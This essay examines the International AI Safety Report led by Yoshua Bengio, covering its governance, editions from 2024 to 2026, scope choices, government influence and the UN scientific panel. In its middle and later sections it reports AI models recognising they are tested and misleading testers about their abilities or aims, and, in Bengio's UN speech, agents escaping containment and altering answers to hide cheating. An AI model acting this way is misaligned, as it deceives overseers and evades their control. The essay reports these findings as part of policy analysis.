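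Governments can still keep an inconvenient point out of the summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted and the line was left out. No single member of Bengio's panel could have kept out a line that Bengio wanted, or insisted on adding one.

The IPCC already had rules for recording dissent. Under the IPCC (2013) principles, governments must do their best to reach consensus, and if they cannot, the IPCC explains the differing views and records them on request. According to slides from a 2025 conference, posted online by the European scientists' network ENSSER (2025), authors must also record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus. The important difference is that Bengio could decide alone when an argument was over, while IPCC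 delegates have to keep negotiating until they agree or formally conclude that they can't.

Having governments approve every line of a summary makes the IPCC slow. The Interlaken session ran two days over, and by the last night many delegates from developing countries had already left. A full assessment takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, whereas Bengio had about six months for his first report. But governments that have approved a summary this way find it easier to use in their own policies and harder to disown. The countries at Bletchley had only agreed to support a report, and the rules did not require them to endorse Bengio's findings.

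Bengio was wary of the IPCC's experience. The day after the summit, he told Hemmadi he worried that governments and industry would press him to weaken his conclusions, though the short timetable might give them less time to interfere. The later rules probably protected him better than the timetable did, because governments could lobby him but could not vote on the text.

Pouget and colleagues thought no single process could be quick, independent and supported by governments everywhere. They recommended both a broad UN assessment that governments would help write and a yearly report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists and permanently housed outside the British government. The UN has since set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Mila reports that Bengio co-chaired the panel's first report, in 2026.

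## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

Bengio met his six-month deadline, publishing the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, because such systems had advanced particularly quickly.

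Five years earlier, the best language models could rarely write a coherent paragraph. Some models could now hold conversations on many subjects and write short programs. Some of the experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. AI was already causing harm through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs. It might also help terrorists, or escape human control, but the experts had no consensus on how likely that was. They knew of no technique that gave a quantitative guarantee of an advanced model's safety.

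Bengio listed the report's gaps in a note at the end. He had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted only a few civil society groups. He wanted to hear from both for the next edition, and to say more about AI's effects on the environment and the unequal spread of its benefits.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. There were now 96 contributors, and the reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu. The report said that AI had improved markedly at programming and scientific reasoning since May 2024. Many companies were also investing in agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight and so bring new risks as well as benefits. This edition added a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave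 more attention to gaps in the evidence and the obstacles to managing risk.

Part of this edition was out of date on publication. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 beat many human experts on some tests and had made a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that he had thought was out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

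### The Key Updates and the second edition

By October 2025 Bengio had decided that a yearly report was too slow and began issuing shorter Key Updates between editions. In the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) attributed recent gains largely to "reasoning models". Developers train these models by rewarding correct solutions, and let them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering.

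| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions | Under 5% (models from early 2024) | About 26% (August 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% (2025) |
| Length of task that agents complete half the time | 18 minutes (2024) | Over 2 hours (2025) |
| Length of coding task that agents complete reliably | Under 10 minutes (early 2025) | About 30 minutes (early 2026) |

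The last two rows differ mainly because they use different standards of success. An agent that completes a two-hour task in half its attempts may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. Task length here means the time a human would need.

Bengio and his colleagues treated the test scores with caution. Some models had probably seen the questions during training, and in one study, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Success rates on realistic office tasks remained low. The report also described laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers about their abilities or aims.

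The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared in November and covered safeguards. According to the AAP press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with contributions from over 100 experts. The half-hour figure for reliable coding comes from this edition. It included more evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. It also reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures were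 still voluntary.

The report's capability figures quickly became outdated. The second edition included a projection that, if the pace of progress held, by 2030 AI would manage well-defined software tasks lasting several days. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, much closer to that level than the projection implied.

Safeguards have improved less. AISI now considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Bengio's team wrote something similar in May 2024. Political attitudes have changed more since 2023, when British officials treated catastrophic loss of control as hypothetical. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We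 need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI.

### The evidence dilemma and a narrower scope

Bengio and his colleagues call the central problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

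In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released the models with extra safeguards that might prove unnecessary. The dilemma is harder for a legislature, which cannot change a law as easily as a company can adjust a filter.

The dilemma also helps explain why the second edition covered less. Bengio wrote that, after extensive consultation, the team had narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new UN panel. The team therefore dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Market concentration and the global divide in AI research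 no longer had their own sections, as they had in 2025.

This reasoning is sensible but does not fully account for the choices. The second edition still covers scams and non-consensual intimate images, whose occurrence it describes as well documented, so the choices cannot rest on uncertainty alone. Bengio had also promised in 2024 to say more about the environment and the global divide. The 2025 edition had a section on each, but the second edition, a year later, had neither.

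AISI, which hosts most of the Secretariat, had shifted its own work away from bias a year earlier. There is no evidence that it asked the writers to do the same, and the UN panel is enough to explain the report's shift, but the coincidence is awkward for a report presented as independent.

### Who influences the text

Bengio has final say over the Report and has publicly expressed strong views on its subject. He also sat on the board that advised AISI, whose staff help run the Secretariat. AISI does its own AI safety research, so its employees were coordinating a review of a field that includes their employer's work.

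The second edition lists nine Secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila. One of the five, Cassidy MacNeil, is also operations lead in Bengio's office. In 2025, Britain nominated DSIT's chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, to the Expert Advisory Panel.

Governments had influence over the report's content but no veto. Bengio wrote in the first two reports that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", and every edition states that the writers, led by him, had full discretion over the content. But he also thanked the panel, most of whose members governments had nominated, for shaping the interim report's scope and commenting on the full draft. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page about the first full edition, therefore went too far in denying any government or industry influence over the content.

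His choice of colleagues is better evidence. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype, has been a senior adviser on all three reports. Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*, joined the writing group for the first full edition and stayed for the second. Other advisers, such as Stuart Russell and, from 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, share Bengio's fears. Yann LeCun, who does not share them, is on none of the lists, though his job at Meta would have kept him out of the interim report anyway.

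Four contributors to the interim report had also reviewed the British government's frontier AI paper in October 2023: Bengio, Narayanan, John McDermid and Paul Christiano. Three of the paper's other four reviewers worked for AI companies, whose input Bengio had excluded.

The range of reviewers has since widened. The second edition's acknowledgements list about 30 civil society organisations, including groups from Africa and Asia, and 18 companies, including OpenAI. Because the drafts have not been published, outsiders cannot easily tell how much these reviewers changed the report.

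Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only panel member to record a disagreement in the interim report. He thought its tone "excessively negative". He worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take the report less seriously. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission, and asked for more on education and democracy.

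Bengio does not seem to have answered Seoighe publicly, but the next edition gave a partial reply in its opening. It said that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, and that the focus on risk was a choice of subject. Seoighe's request for broader coverage was less successful, given the cuts of 2026. Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its table of contents. Panel members may have been more satisfied, or may have seen little point in a printed objection.

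The Report is far more even-handed than Bengio's speeches, which is the best sign that he has not simply written his own opinions into it. In February 2026, he and his colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress would slow or plateau before 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

### Chair and campaigner

Bengio tries to keep the two roles apart by saying which one he is speaking in. When the second edition came out, he said in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with Transformer, that risk management was falling behind AI's capabilities and that this put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He spoke as a researcher, not as Chair, when he predicted that countries would see an international agreement as being in their own interest, and again when he answered "I really don't know" to a question about whether anyone would solve alignment in time.

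He also said in the interview that the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench political power got too little attention. His Report had just dropped its separate section on market concentration, although he had the authority to keep it. This suggests that his priorities alone did not determine the Report's scope.

In September, Bengio went much further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), saying that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. He called the dangers "real and imminent" and asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and reporting of all security incidents. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release.

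The Report could not have made these demands, and Bengio did not mention it or his position as Chair in the speech. Three weeks later he signed an open letter, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

His careful practice protects the Report from being quoted as support for his proposals, but it can't make him a neutral judge of the evidence. Diplomats who hear him call for licensing in September may well remember that when they read his next assessment, and the Report's prestige is part of the reason the Security Council would want to hear him.

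### The United States and other governments

In January 2025 the panel included an American, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. That July, the UK government's membership notice for the *International AI Safety Report* still listed a US nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The second edition names 29 countries and three international bodies, but not the United States.

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so the reason is unknown. American officials may have objected to the findings, or they may have been following a wider policy, since the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. A nominee who disliked particular passages could have asked for a note of dissent, which slightly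 favours the wider explanation, though a government that did not want to be associated with the Report would probably not have asked for one.

Despite the withdrawal, the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second edition. The loss is mainly political, because the government with the most power over these companies no longer supports the shared account of the evidence.

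Support from the other countries is also limited. They nominate panel members, but the Report does not represent their views. Ministers have used their forewords to stress their own priorities. In 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, hoped that shared understanding would "enable adoption", and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for fair access to computing power and data.

Governments have mostly used the Report as background for summits in Seoul, Paris and then Delhi. Panel members are also expected to promote it at home, and the UK had the 2025 summary translated into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry that was updated in June 2026, presents the second edition and names the Australians who worked on it. This shows that officials are distributing the Report, but not that it has changed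 a policy.

### The UN panel and the search for a permanent home

Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described its own version of the evidence dilemma.

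The panel, which Bengio also helps lead, has a much broader remit than his International AI Safety Report. It covers human rights, the environment, culture and child safety, along with AI's benefits for health, education and farming, and these include some subjects that the report dropped. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa put more weight on the forces driving AI, which she thought would not deliver its benefits.

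The UN also gives the panel a larger audience. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the panel's findings informed a meeting of all 193 member states that the UN convened in Geneva that July. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, and its next annual report is due for a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

The future of the International AI Safety Report is less settled. In early 2025 the UK said it would provide the Secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term home for the report, and that Bengio would remain Chair for that year. For the second edition, Bengio remained Chair and AISI continued to provide the Secretariat.

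Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), named three possible hosts, including the international network of AI safety institutes. They thought the UN could also take on the work, but that running both assessments in one organisation might make the Report slower, less focused and less independent. The network has since become less obviously suitable. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that the network had a new name, centred on measurement and evaluation, and that the UK would coordinate it. Moving the Report there would leave it close to the British government. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public decision on a new host and no announced date for a third edition.
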